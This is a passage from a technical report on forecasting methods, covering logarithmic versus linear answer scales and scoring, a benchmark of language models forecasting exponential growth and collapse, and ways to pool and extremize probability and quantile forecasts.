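
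After conversion to ordinary numbers, the forecasts on the logarithmic axis were strongly skewed, with long tails of high values, and the skew was larger for forecasts further ahead. Forecasts on the linear axis had almost no skew. As the deadline approached, the median of the combined forecast moved closer to the truth, but its 80% interval did not shrink at the same rate. A week before the Canadian question closed, the combined forecast put 10% of its probability below 38 cases, although Canada had already reported 260 and a running total cannot fall. Metaculus gave forecasters no way to rule out a range completely, which may partly explain this.

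A curve that looks modest on a logarithmic axis can imply a very wide range of values. For example, a symmetric bell curve that peaks at 1,000 cases, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, has a p5 of about 150, a p95 of about 6,600 and a mean of about 1,900. The single most likely number of cases is about 270, because the same width of axis covers fewer numbers toward the left, so each number there gets more of the probability. A forecaster who puts the peak at 1,000 to mean that 1,000 is the most likely number has therefore entered a different forecast from the one they intended.

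McAndrew and colleagues suspected this kind of misunderstanding but could not test it, because they did not ask forecasters what they meant. They cite earlier research showing that people understand exponentials and logarithms poorly. They also couldn't separate the effect of the axis from that of the questions, since different questions used different axes. They propose an experiment that randomly assigns the same questions to the two axes.

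The skewed forecasts nevertheless scored better than the linear ones, especially two and three weeks ahead. The study used the weighted interval score, which combines the scores of many intervals with the error of the median. According to *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), this score approaches the CRPS as the number of intervals grows. The skewed forecasts probably did better because most people guessed too low, and the long upper tail reached the high numbers that occurred. In a shrinking outbreak, the same tail would have made the scores worse. The result is therefore weak evidence for the logarithmic axis, and it does not show whether the curves matched what people believed.

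### Scoring on a logarithmic scale

The CRPS is in the units of the question, so large outbreaks dominate an average over many forecasts. A single-number forecast of twice the true count has a CRPS of 100 for an outbreak of 100 cases and 100,000 for an outbreak of 100,000. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, recommend considering a transformation, such as the natural logarithm, of both the forecast and the outcome before scoring. With the natural logarithm, both scores in this example become ln 2, or about 0.69. The score remains proper, and quantile forecasts are easy to transform because the p90 of the logarithm is the logarithm of the p90.

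The logarithmic error also has a natural meaning for anything that grows exponentially. If an outbreak starts at y₀ and grows at rate r for a time t, it reaches y₀e^(rt). A forecaster who assumes the rate r̂ instead makes a logarithmic error of

ln(y₀e^(r̂t)) − ln(y₀e^(rt)) = (r̂ − r)t,

which is the error in the growth rate multiplied by the time. The size of the outbreak drops out.

When the typical spread of outcomes is proportional to their size, taking logarithms also makes the spread about the same for small and large outbreaks, so neither dominates the average score. In a doctoral thesis, Bosse (2024) reports that log-transforming the forecasts in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a collection of predictions from many teams, distributed the scores more evenly across time and place and changed the ranking of the forecasters.

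The main objection to logarithmic scales is that many losses grow in proportion to the absolute error. A hospital that prepares for 10,000 patients too many wastes far more than one that prepares for 10 too many, even if both forecasts were wrong by the same factor. A logarithmic scale also gives the difference between 1 and 3 cases the same weight as the difference between 10,000 and 30,000, although the smaller difference may be due to chance.

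Bosse and colleagues found that logarithmic scoring also penalises forecasters less than linear scoring does for missing the end of an outbreak. Suppose weekly cases rise from 1,000 to 4,000 while a forecaster expects them to stay at 1,000. The error is 3,000 cases, or 1.39 in natural logarithms. If cases then fall back to 1,000 while the forecaster expects growth to continue to 16,000, the error is 15,000 cases, or 2.77 in logarithms. The missed downturn produces five times the error of the missed upswing on the linear scale, but only twice the error on the logarithmic scale.

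Another way to compare outbreaks of different sizes is to divide each CRPS by the average error of a simple benchmark forecast, as *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) describes. This removes the units, but a forecast of a million cases when 500 occur still gets an enormous score.

### More capable models and runaway growth

Most research on how language models forecast quantities that can multiply comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. As the previous section mentioned, Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models can do better on Brier scores but worse on CRPS. Their results depend heavily on the kind of growth and on how the forecasts are scored.

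*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in the style of Civilization. Computer players play to turn 60, when the program pauses the game and writes a report on each civilization's cities, technology, treasury and wars. Models read the report and forecast the state of the game 30 to 210 turns later. The game then resumes to produce the answers, which no model can have memorised. The models answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly, so misreading the report does not explain their forecasting errors.

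Merrill and colleagues compared the accuracy of 28 models with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many public benchmarks. They used rank correlation, which is +1 if the more capable model always forecasts better and −1 if it always forecasts worse. For CRPS, the correlation was +0.67 at 30 turns and −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02) at 210 turns. For the game's yes/no questions, measured by Brier score, the correlation was +0.45.

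The p90 caused most of the reversal. On the four quantities that often collapse in the game (treasury, territory, population and number of cities), the correlation for the p90's pinball loss fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while the correlation for the p10 stayed about the same. More capable models raised their p90 as these quantities grew, so it was too high when a war or a collapse ended the growth. The treasury fell more than 40% from its peak in 91% of the games. Without the treasury questions, the correlation at 210 turns weakened to −0.26 and was no longer significant.

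Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics to find out whether growth or collapse was responsible. They used a standard model that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Cases grew quickly until an intervention cut transmission by 30% to 70%. The language models received 60 days of unlabeled, rising numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. A control set had straight-line growth followed by the same kind of drop. The table shows the correlation between capability and accuracy (measured by CRPS) on these and several real data sets. The last column shows how much the correlation rose when the prompt included a description of the numbers.

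| Data | Correlation | Change after naming the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 | +0.24 |
| Straight-line growth with a drop | +0.61 | |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 | +0.88 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, from the end of 2005 | −0.67 | +0.86 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 | 0.00 |
| Measles in US states, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 | +0.36 |
| Influenza, recent US data | +0.14 | |
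| Influenza epidemics, 1919 to 1951 | +0.22 | |

A drop after straight-line growth did not cause a reversal, and neither did a permanent drop in another control. Accelerating growth therefore seems necessary for a reversal. Merrill and colleagues did not test accelerating growth that simply continues, so the study doesn't show whether a collapse is also necessary.

Measles provides the best real-world evidence. Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the growth was known to have ended, so a failure to foresee the end is more likely to appear in those data. The measles data cover 1,339 combinations of state and season from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. The only selection for severity was a minimum of 50 cases at the peak. The correlation was +0.64 two weeks ahead, crossed zero by eight weeks and was about −0.4 at 16 and 20 weeks.

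The influenza results fit the explanation, since influenza grew less explosively, but they are weak evidence for it. Neither positive correlation was significant, and the one for historical epidemics comes from only seven models.

### Why knowing the subject helped only sometimes

Naming the subject helped most for COVID-19, where the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. That prompt gave the country and the start date, so a model may have recalled the outcome instead of forecasting it. The main measles test avoided this by identifying the numbers only as data on a communicable disease. The correlation still rose from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks ahead, but only from −0.49 to −0.39 at 12 weeks. A general warning that the trend "may or may not continue" did not help for COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

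The models had the relevant knowledge about hyperinflation but didn't use it well in their forecasts. Four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly what was happening in the countries. When forecasting late-1980s prices in Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could end the inflation, but it still followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high.

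The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant seems to contribute to the problem. Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 3.1, each with and without this training. On forecasts of simulated epidemics 210 days ahead, it made the CRPS at least ten times worse in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. It never did so on straight-line growth. These models continued the series number by number instead of giving quantiles, so the reversal does not depend on the five-quantile format or on straight lines between quantiles.

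These results don't show what the models believed about the highest 10% of outcomes, because the highest quantile was the p90. Most of the tests on data series used the lowest reasoning setting, but more reasoning is unlikely to remove the effect, since the correlation was −0.56 among the game's 11 models that reasoned by default. The most capable model tested was Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, and stronger models have since replaced it.

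### Newer models and a different result

In November 2026 a larger team published a new version of the benchmark, also called *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026). They tested 24 models, including Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. They replayed each of eight Freeciv games 1,000 times from turn 60, so they could compare the forecasts with a distribution of outcomes instead of a single result. More capable models now did better on numerical questions, with a correlation of +0.59 that was positive at every horizon. On yes/no questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%, the correlation was only +0.18 and could have been due to chance.

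The newer models may have overcome the problem, but the questions changed too. The numerical questions no longer included the treasury, the quantity most prone to collapse, and they ended at turn 210 instead of turn 270. The shorter horizon probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the earlier study already found a correlation of −0.36 at turn 210. The new version also included epidemics in a simulated population of 5,000, and this time described the disease. More capable models forecast these better (a correlation of +0.75), but only 7 of the 24 models beat a standard epidemic formula applied to the information in the report.

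The November paper also found that upper quantiles were usually too low. In the game, 55.8% of outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentile, when at most 25% should have. In the measles data, the share was 82.3% at 20 weeks, and every model's share was above 25%. Naming the disease did not help in a smaller set of matched forecasts, where the share was 85.5% without the name and 91.8% with it.

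This error can occur in the same set of forecasts as upper quantiles that are too high. Most of the measles forecasts in Merrill and colleagues' study were also too low, as the previous section noted. A nonnegative forecast that is too low can't have a CRPS larger than the outcome. Yet o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and one version of Grok 4.1 each had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, against about 400 for three versions of Mistral Large. Only forecasts that were far too high can produce such large averages, and this minority of forecasts decided the ranking.

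The scale determines which of these errors matters more. Suppose ten outbreaks look identical when the forecast is due, but nine end at 1,000 cases and one reaches 100,000. The table shows the average pinball loss for four possible p90s, where lower is better.

| Stated p90 | Loss on the linear scale | Loss on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9,360 | 1.04 |
| 2,000 | 8,910 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 8,910 | 0.41 |
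| 1,000,000 | 98,910 | 0.64 |

Any p90 from 1,000 to 100,000 ties for the best score here on both scales, but the bad answers rank differently on each. On the linear scale, a p90 of 500 scores almost as well as the best, although every outbreak exceeds it, while a p90 of a million is about eleven times worse. On the logarithmic scale, the p90 of 500 is the worst of the four.

Logarithmic scoring could therefore weaken or remove the reversal that Merrill and colleagues found. They did not score the logarithms of the quantities. In the Llama comparison they checked the results using the logarithm of each CRPS, but this only reduces the weight of the largest errors after they have been measured on the linear scale. Their conclusion that a single-threshold Brier score can miss serious errors holds wherever losses are linear. The claim that more capable models forecast explosive growth less well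 is less certain, because it may depend on the linear scale and did not reappear with newer models and different questions.

### Would a logarithmic answer scale help?

No study has compared language models' answers on linear and logarithmic scales for the same quantities. McAndrew and colleagues' data come from people answering different questions, and the other evidence concerns scoring, warnings and labels.

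A logarithmic answer scale could make a fall as easy to express as a rise. A model could forecast the factor by which a quantity will change, with 0.1 for a tenfold fall and 10 for a tenfold rise. Its forecast might then account for a collapse that it would otherwise leave out.

A logarithmic scale could also make the problem worse. Exponential growth is a straight line on that scale, and the obvious forecast is to extend the line. A small slip on the scale also becomes a large error in the quantity, as it does on logarithmic scales for small probabilities. The mpox forecasts suggest that people, too, can draw a much wider range than they intend.

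Until someone tests this, it is safer to ask for quantiles in ordinary units, because a reader can check each one against known limits. In simulated epidemics with populations of at most a million, the larger Llama assistant's average CRPS was about 36 quadrillion, even after the most extreme results were left out. A program given the population could have rejected forecasts that exceeded it. The models received only unlabelled numbers, from which they could not have inferred the limit, and this is a good reason to include it in the question.

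The question should also include the quantity's history. In a city simulator in the November tests, removing the history raised the models' average loss from 0.065 to 0.115, and showing only the last two years did not undo the increase. If growth might end before the forecast date, it is worth asking for the probability that it ends, then for separate quantiles for each case. This addresses a possible collapse directly, though nobody has shown that it improves accuracy.

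When a p90 is more than about ten times the p50, the program should normally interpolate on a logarithmic scale, unless the forecaster expects two separate outcomes with a gap between them. The score should depend on how the forecast will be used. A linear CRPS suits a budget or a number of hospital beds, while a logarithmic CRPS suits a question about how fast something is growing. If both uses matter, reporting both scores shows whether a ranking of forecasters depends on a few very large misses.

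## Combining probabilities and making the result more extreme

A combination of several forecasts is usually more accurate than a single forecast. The method of combining them matters most when some forecasts are close to 0% or 100%, which is also where the answer format distorts them most.

### Four ways to combine probabilities

The most common method is the linear pool, which is the average of the probabilities. The median is the middle forecast. The trimmed mean is the average after dropping the highest and lowest forecasts. The logarithmic pool averages the forecasters' log-odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of their odds, and converts the result into a probability.

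Suppose one forecaster puts an event at 0.001% and another at 10%. The linear pool, which is the average of the two probabilities, is about 5%. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of their odds, which are 1 to 99,999 and 1 to 9. The result is odds of about 1 to 949, or a probability of about 0.1%.

Which answer is better depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one has the right model and the other has the wrong one, and nobody can tell which is which, there is a 50% chance that the risk is 10%, so 5% is correct. If both reason well from different evidence, the forecaster who said 0.001% must have strong evidence against the event. That evidence barely affects the linear pool, since raising the forecast a hundredfold to 0.1% would only move the pool from 5.00% to 5.05%.

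The logarithmic pool also gives the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are combined. Suppose two forecasts are 10% and 50%, and then a report appears that is four times as likely to be published if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. The report multiplies each forecast's odds by four, which raises the forecasts to 31% and 80%. The logarithmic pool of these updated forecasts is 57%. Combining the original forecasts first gives 25%, and updating that on the report also gives 57%. The linear pool gives 55% if the forecasters update first and 63% if they combine first.

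### What floors and zeros do to a pool

Because the logarithmic pool is sensitive to small probabilities, the answer scale can greatly change its result. If a whole-number scale turns the 0.001% in the first example into 1%, the pooled forecast becomes 3.2%, about thirty times higher. If the scale turns it into 0%, the odds are zero and the pooled forecast is 0%, whatever the other forecast is.

Adding forecasters weakens the effect but does not remove it. In the table, four of the five forecasts are 2%, 3%, 5% and 10%. The fifth forecaster believes the probability is 0.001%, and the columns show what the scale or the analyst might record instead.

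| Method | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Median | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.8% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 0% |

Analysts usually avoid the 0% by replacing zeros with a small positive number, called a floor. The combined forecast then depends on a number that no forecaster gave. A floor of 0.1% gives 2.0% here, and a floor of one in a billion would give about 0.1%. The median and the trimmed mean avoid this problem, but they ignore how low the lowest forecast is, and that forecast might be the most informative one in the group.

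Preventing false zeros by asking for decimals or a "1 in X" answer is better than repairing them afterwards. If the data already contain zeros, the analyst should calculate the pooled probability with two or three different floors. If the results differ by a factor of ten, the data can't support a precise figure.

### Why two forecasts of two-thirds can make four-fifths

All four methods give a result between the lowest and highest forecasts, which can be too cautious. Satopää and Ungar (2015) point out in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that if several people independently reach 90% from different evidence, the evidence as a whole supports more than 90%. Extremizing accounts for this by moving the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%.

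*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates the problem with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one coin at random, so before any evidence, the probability that it is two-headed (the prior) is 1/2. Someone then tosses the coin and gets heads, which is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so the odds that it is two-headed rise from 1:1 to 2:1 and the probability rises to 2/3.

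If two forecasters saw the same toss land heads, both say 2/3 and the combined forecast should be 2/3. If each saw a different toss land heads, the odds double twice and the combined forecast should be 4/5. The two forecasts are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can give the correct answer in both.

Some cases fall in between. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the question is whether its next toss will land heads. The prior is again 1/2, and one toss that lands heads raises the probability to 2/3. If two forecasters each saw a different toss land heads, their forecasts should combine to 3/4. This is lower than 4/5 because both tosses are evidence about the bias, and even someone who knew the bias exactly could not be sure of the next toss.

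All three results fit one formula, in which P is the combined probability and logit means log-odds:

logit(P) = a × (average of the forecasters' logits).

If a is 1, P is the ordinary logarithmic pool, and a larger a makes P more extreme. A forecast of 2/3 has log-odds of ln 2 and a forecast of 3/4 has log-odds of ln 3, so moving from 2/3 to 3/4 requires an a of ln 3/ln 2 ≈ 1.58. Moving from 2/3 to 4/5, which has log-odds of ln 4, requires an a of exactly 2.

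| What the forecasters saw | Two forecasts of 2/3 | a | Ten forecasts of 2/3 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same toss | 66.7% | 1 | 66.7% | 1 |
| Different tosses of a coin of unknown bias | 75% | 1.58 | 91.7% | 3.46 |
| Different tosses of a fair or two-headed coin | 80% | 2 | 99.9% | 10 |

The correct a can be anywhere from 1 to the number of forecasters, so for a large group the combined forecast could fall almost anywhere from mild agreement to near certainty. According to Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), no method can guarantee good results without some assumption about how the forecasters' information overlaps.

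### Averages of calibrated forecasts are not calibrated

The two-headed coin also shows why the linear pool is underconfident even when every forecaster is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster gives a 2/3 probability that the coin is two-headed after seeing heads and 0% after seeing tails, since tails proves the coin is fair. Over many draws, both kinds of forecast match the observed rates.

A coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and two forecasters each see a different toss. If both see heads, their average probability that the coin is two-headed is 67%, but the correct probability is 80%. If only one sees heads, their average is 33%, but the coin cannot be two-headed. The average is too close to 50% in both cases. Its expected Brier score is 0.139, compared with 0.167 for either forecaster alone and 0.100 for the best possible combination.

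The logarithmic pool scores 0.111 because a single 0% forecast makes the pooled forecast 0%. That is correct here, since the forecaster who saw tails has proof. But the pooled forecast would also be 0% if a forecaster without proof answered 0% only because the scale had nothing between 0% and 1%.

As Satopää and Ungar summarize it, Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated and always lies too close to the long-run rate of the event. Satopää and Ungar extend the result to forecasts of quantities such as economic growth and explain it through variance. A calibrated forecaster with more information gives forecasts that vary more from question to question, so forecasts that combined everyone's information would vary at least as much as those of the best-informed forecaster. Averages vary less, and medians tend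 to as well.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, separated the gains from different methods of combining forecasts in geopolitical tournaments into less bias, less noise (random error) and more information. They found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise.

*Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) finds that averaged forecasts become more underconfident as the forecasters differ more. It proposes removing the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging.

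### How shared information changes the correction

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar turned the coin argument into a general model. They treat all the information about an event as many tiny pieces, each counting for or against it, and the event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees only some of the pieces and gives the correct probability based on them. The right correction depends on the number of forecasters, the share of all the information that each one has, and how much their information overlaps.

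They measure the correction on the probit scale, which converts a probability into a position on a bell curve and behaves much like log-odds. For N forecasters who each have a share δ of the information, and who have a proportion λ of that share in common with any other forecaster, the factor is

γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = N / ((N − 1)λ + 1).

The table applies this to two forecasters who each have 30% of the information and both say 2/3.

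| Proportion in common | Factor | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 67% |
| Half | 1.44 | 73% |
| None | 2.65 | 87% |

If each of them had 60% of the information and they still had half of it in common, the factor would be 1.89 and the combined forecast would be 79%. So better-informed forecasters need more extremizing if the overlap stays the same. In practice, the overlap usually rises with expertise, because experts on a subject tend to know the same things. In the Good Judgment Project, which supplied the forecasts that Friedman and colleagues rounded, forecasts from people who rated their own expertise highly seemed to need less extremizing. Forecasts from teams of superforecasters, who share articles and arguments, often needed little or none.

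The model also explains why extremizing helps on average but not every time. If the forecasters have different amounts of information, a forecast that combines everything they know is more extreme than the average forecast more than half the time. But the correct extremizing factor for a single question can take any value, even a negative one. For example, two people might both say 60% because they have seen the same good news and each knows a different, smaller piece of bad news. The best combined forecast counts the good news once and both pieces of bad news, so it can be below 50%.

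### Away from the prior, not away from 50%

Extremizing is usually described as moving the forecast towards the nearer end of the scale, 0% or 100%. This works in the coin examples because the prior is 1/2. In general, the forecast should move away from the prior, because the forecasters' evidence moved them in that direction.

Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, and if they have seen different signs, the combined forecast should be higher than 30%. Moving it towards 0% would treat their evidence for rain as evidence against it.

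The formula needs one change to allow for this, where π is the prior:

logit(P) = logit(π) + a × (average logit − logit(π)).

With a = 2, a forecast of 30% becomes 42% if the prior is 20% and 16% if the prior is 50%. The choice of prior therefore matters far more here than the choice between the linear and the logarithmic pool.

For rare events, the difference can be very large. Neyman describes a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times as likely to be positive for people who have it as for people who don't. One positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%. Suppose two doctors run different tests on the same patient, and both get a positive result and say 1%. If the tests are independent, the combined probability is about 9%. Extremizing away from 50% with a = 2 gives 0.01%, about 900 times too low.

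In practice, one-off events have no agreed prior. The share of similar past questions that resolved Yes is a reasonable substitute, but someone has to judge which questions are similar. The formula can also be written as a × (average logit) + (1 − a) × logit(π), where the second term is a constant. Platt scaling fits a and this constant to past outcomes, so no one has to choose the base point. This works only if the new questions resemble the old ones.

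### What human forecasts show

The evidence for extremizing comes mainly from the Good Judgment Project. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. In their model, each person's log-odds equal the correct log-odds divided by a, plus random error, which gives the formula with a single number a. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, a discussion of the paper, the model's statistical assumptions did not fit the real forecasts. The method still had better Brier scores than the mean, the median, the ordinary logarithmic pool and Ranjan and Gneiting's correction, which applies an adjustable curve to the linear pool.

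Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar tested their information model on 44 superforecasters and 123 events, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a certain date. Between 17 and 34 people forecast each event. The researchers replaced answers of 0% and 100% with 0.1% and 99.9%. They estimated the amount of shared information separately for each event, using only the forecasts, so they could not tune the method to known outcomes.

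| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always forecasting 19%, the share of events that happened | 0.152 |
| Linear pool | 0.132 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.128 |
| Information model | 0.123 |

The information model improved on the linear pool by 7% and was better calibrated and better at separating likely from unlikely events. The paper presents this as an illustration, and the sample is too small to rank methods whose scores are this close. The model also uses a prior of 50%, although only 23 of the 123 events happened. The right prior was probably lower, so a better-designed version may do better than this test suggests.

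Metaculus data are less favorable to extremizing. On 847 resolved yes/no questions, the linear pool of all forecasts had a Brier score of 0.138 and the logarithmic pool 0.130. Extremizing the logarithmic pool with a = 2.5 left the Brier score almost unchanged at 0.131 but worsened the average log score from −0.409 to −0.430 (higher is better). One likely reason is that Metaculus forecasters already share much of their information, since they can read each other's comments and often see the community's forecast.

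The two scores differ because extremizing does the most harm near 0% and 100%. If a pooled forecast of 5% is correct, extremizing it away from 50% with a = 2.5 changes it to 0.06%. The expected Brier score worsens by only 0.002, but the expected log score falls by 0.17. A value of a chosen by Brier score can therefore be risky for rare events.

In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) worked out the best way to combine forecasts under several assumptions about what the experts know, and found that the best combined forecast is sometimes less extreme than the average. One clear case is when forecasters are overconfident. Friedman and colleagues' data suggest that many of the most extreme answers from ordinary forecasters were overconfident, and extremizing would make those answers worse.

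*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* also objects that *a* is an extra number the analyst has to choose. The value that works best on a set of past questions will always look good on those questions. This criticism doesn't apply to the test on superforecasters, because the correction there came from the forecasts alone, but it is a good reason to distrust any fixed value copied from another data set.

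### Scoring rules and time limits

Extremizing may also look better than it is because of how tournaments set up their questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) examined the score that platforms such as Good Judgment Open used, which was a forecaster's Brier score averaged over the days the question was open. If the event happens early, the question closes early, and those few days count as much as the whole period would have otherwise.

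This makes the score improper. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of the period and can't happen afterwards. A forecaster who honestly says 60% during the first half, then 0%, has an expected score of

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × ½ × 0.6² = 0.168.

Forecasting 75% instead of 60% improves the expected score to 0.150. Under an ordinary Brier score, 75% would have done worse than 60%, at 0.2625 against 0.240. In a more extreme example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year. The forecast with the best expected score during those two weeks is 74%.

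Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the flaw to IARPA, the intelligence research agency that ran the tournaments, but the other participants voted against fixing it. Sempere and Lawsen conclude that some of the published gains from extremizing might disappear under a proper score, though they guess the effect is small. In their examples, the flawed score shifts the comparison between honest and extremized forecasts by 10% to 20%, while the Good Judgment Project's lead over other teams was 35% to 72%.

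The direction of the flaw also limits what it can explain. When only a Yes can close a question early, the score always rewards higher probabilities. It can make moving 60% up to 75% look good, but it makes moving 20% down to 10% look worse than it is. Most questions in these tournaments resolved No, so many useful corrections must have been downward. However, forecasters who respond to the incentive give inflated probabilities, and extremizing partly undoes the inflation for forecasts below 50%. That gain is real, but it comes from the tournament's scoring and wouldn't carry over to forecasters judged by a proper score.

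Old forecasts have a similar effect. Suppose an event is equally likely to happen at any time during a question's 100 days, and a forecaster says 20% at the start. If it has not happened after 80 days, the remaining chance is about 4%, but a forecaster who has not updated is still recorded at 20%. Moving the pool towards 0% improves it, even though the forecasters' evidence doesn't need adding up. Giving recent forecasts more weight works better. On the Metaculus questions, this improved the logarithmic pool's Brier score from 0.130 to 0.116, nearly twice the gain from replacing the linear pool with the logarithmic one.

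### Spread-out information or a squeezed scale

Jonathan Baron and colleagues described two reasons for extremizing in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). One is that information is spread across forecasters. The other is the answer scale's end-of-scale effect, in which random errors pull the average towards the middle even when everyone has the same evidence and belief.

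Either cause can produce the same underconfident pool, and a single value of a can correct either one, but each needs a different base point. A bounded scale squeezes answers towards its middle, so the correction should move them away from 50%. If the cause is spread-out information, the correction should move them away from the prior. In the rain example, where the base rate is 20% and the average forecast is 30%, a squeezed scale means that the forecasters' real beliefs are below 30%, while spread-out information means that the best combined forecast is above 30%. If both causes are present, the corrections could cancel out.

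The causes also respond differently to changes that an analyst can make:

- **Averaging method.** Errors that can only go upwards shift the mean much more than the median. If the mean needs a lot of extremizing and the median needs little, the scale is the likelier cause. Spread-out information makes both of them underconfident.
- **Number of forecasters.** The analyst can draw random groups of two, five and twenty forecasters and find the best a for each size. With spread-out information, the best a grows with the size of the group, as in the coin table. With a squeezed scale, it should stay about the same.
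- **Individual calibration.** If individual forecasters are well calibrated and only their average is underconfident, their information is spread out. If each forecaster's own answers are too close to 50%, the scale or the forecaster's caution is responsible.
- **Answer format.** Allowing decimals or "1 in X" answers should reduce a squeeze at the ends of the scale, but it can't change who knows what.

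A value of a fitted to one format may therefore be wrong for another. Suppose several forecasters believe 2%, but answer 4.3% because a percentage scale shrinks their log-odds by a fifth. Their evidence is partly separate, so their beliefs should be combined with a = 1.6, which gives 0.2%. The analyst, who sees only the answers, finds from past questions that a = 2 works best, because it corrects for both the shrinkage and the separate evidence. It also gives 0.2%. If a better format then lets the forecasters state 2%, a = 2 gives 0.04%, almost five times too low. The better format would appear to make the forecasts worse unless the analyst refitted a.

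No published comparison of answer formats, with either people or models, appears to have fitted the extremizing parameter *a* separately for each format. Without separate fitting, a test of formats on combined forecasts partly measures how well an old correction suits the new format.

### Choosing a pool and a correction

The choice between linear and logarithmic pools matters little when all forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, because the two usually differ by less than three percentage points. Winkler and Poses (1993), quoted by Lichtendahl and colleagues, wrote that simple averages seem to work as well as or better than more complicated methods.

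For forecasts close to 0% or 100%, the logarithmic pool is the better default if the forecasters are competent and the answer format let them state small probabilities. The linear pool is safer when some answers may be careless or when forecasters disagree about which model of the world is right. If a decision depends on a small risk, reporting both results is useful, because a gap such as 0.1% versus 5% shows that the forecasters' disagreement matters more than either combined figure.

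Extremizing needs evidence from resolved questions of the same kind, asked in the same format and answered by a similar group of forecasters. Without it, a = 1 (no extremizing) is the sensible choice for people who have discussed the question, and for repeated answers from one language model, which share nearly all of their information. For people who worked separately from different sources, a value slightly above 1 is reasonable only if there is a defensible prior to move away from. The case for extremizing is weakest for rare events, where the prior is uncertain, a small change in a can change the answer tenfold, and there are few outcomes to reveal the mistake.

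## Combining numerical forecasts

Two forecasters can be equally uncertain about a number and still disagree about its likely value. A method of combining their forecasts either adds that disagreement to the combined uncertainty or averages it out, so the results can be very different.

### Two ways to average distributions

Suppose two forecasters of next year's economic growth both give normal curves with a variance of 1. The first has a mean of 0% and the second a mean of 4%.

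One way to combine numerical forecasts is to pick a value and average the probabilities that the forecasters give to an outcome below it. For growth below 1%, the first forecaster gives 84.1% and the second gives 0.1%, so the average is 42.1%. Repeating this at every value produces a whole distribution, called the linear pool.

The other way is to pick a quantile and average the forecasters' values for it. Their p90s are 1.28% and 5.28%, so the combined p90 is 3.28%. Repeating this for every quantile produces the quantile average.

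| | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 2% |
| Variance | 5 | 1 |
| 80% interval | −0.8% to 4.8% | 0.7% to 3.3% |
| Chance of growth between 1% and 3% | 16% | 68% |

The variance of the linear pool is the average of the forecasters' variances plus the variance of their means. Here that is 1 + 4 = 5, because each mean is two points from their average. The quantile average of two normal curves is another normal curve, with the average of their means and the average of their standard deviations. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler showed in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) that the two methods always have the same mean and that the quantile average has the lower variance.

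The last row shows the danger of the quantile average. Each forecaster gives growth between 1% and 3% only a 16% chance, but the quantile average makes it the most likely result.

### Why the forecasters disagree

Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, recommend choosing the combining method according to why the forecasters disagree. If the forecasters all estimate the same thing with random errors, the errors should cancel, which favours the quantile average. If each forecaster describes a different way the world might work, the disagreement is real uncertainty, and the linear pool keeps it.

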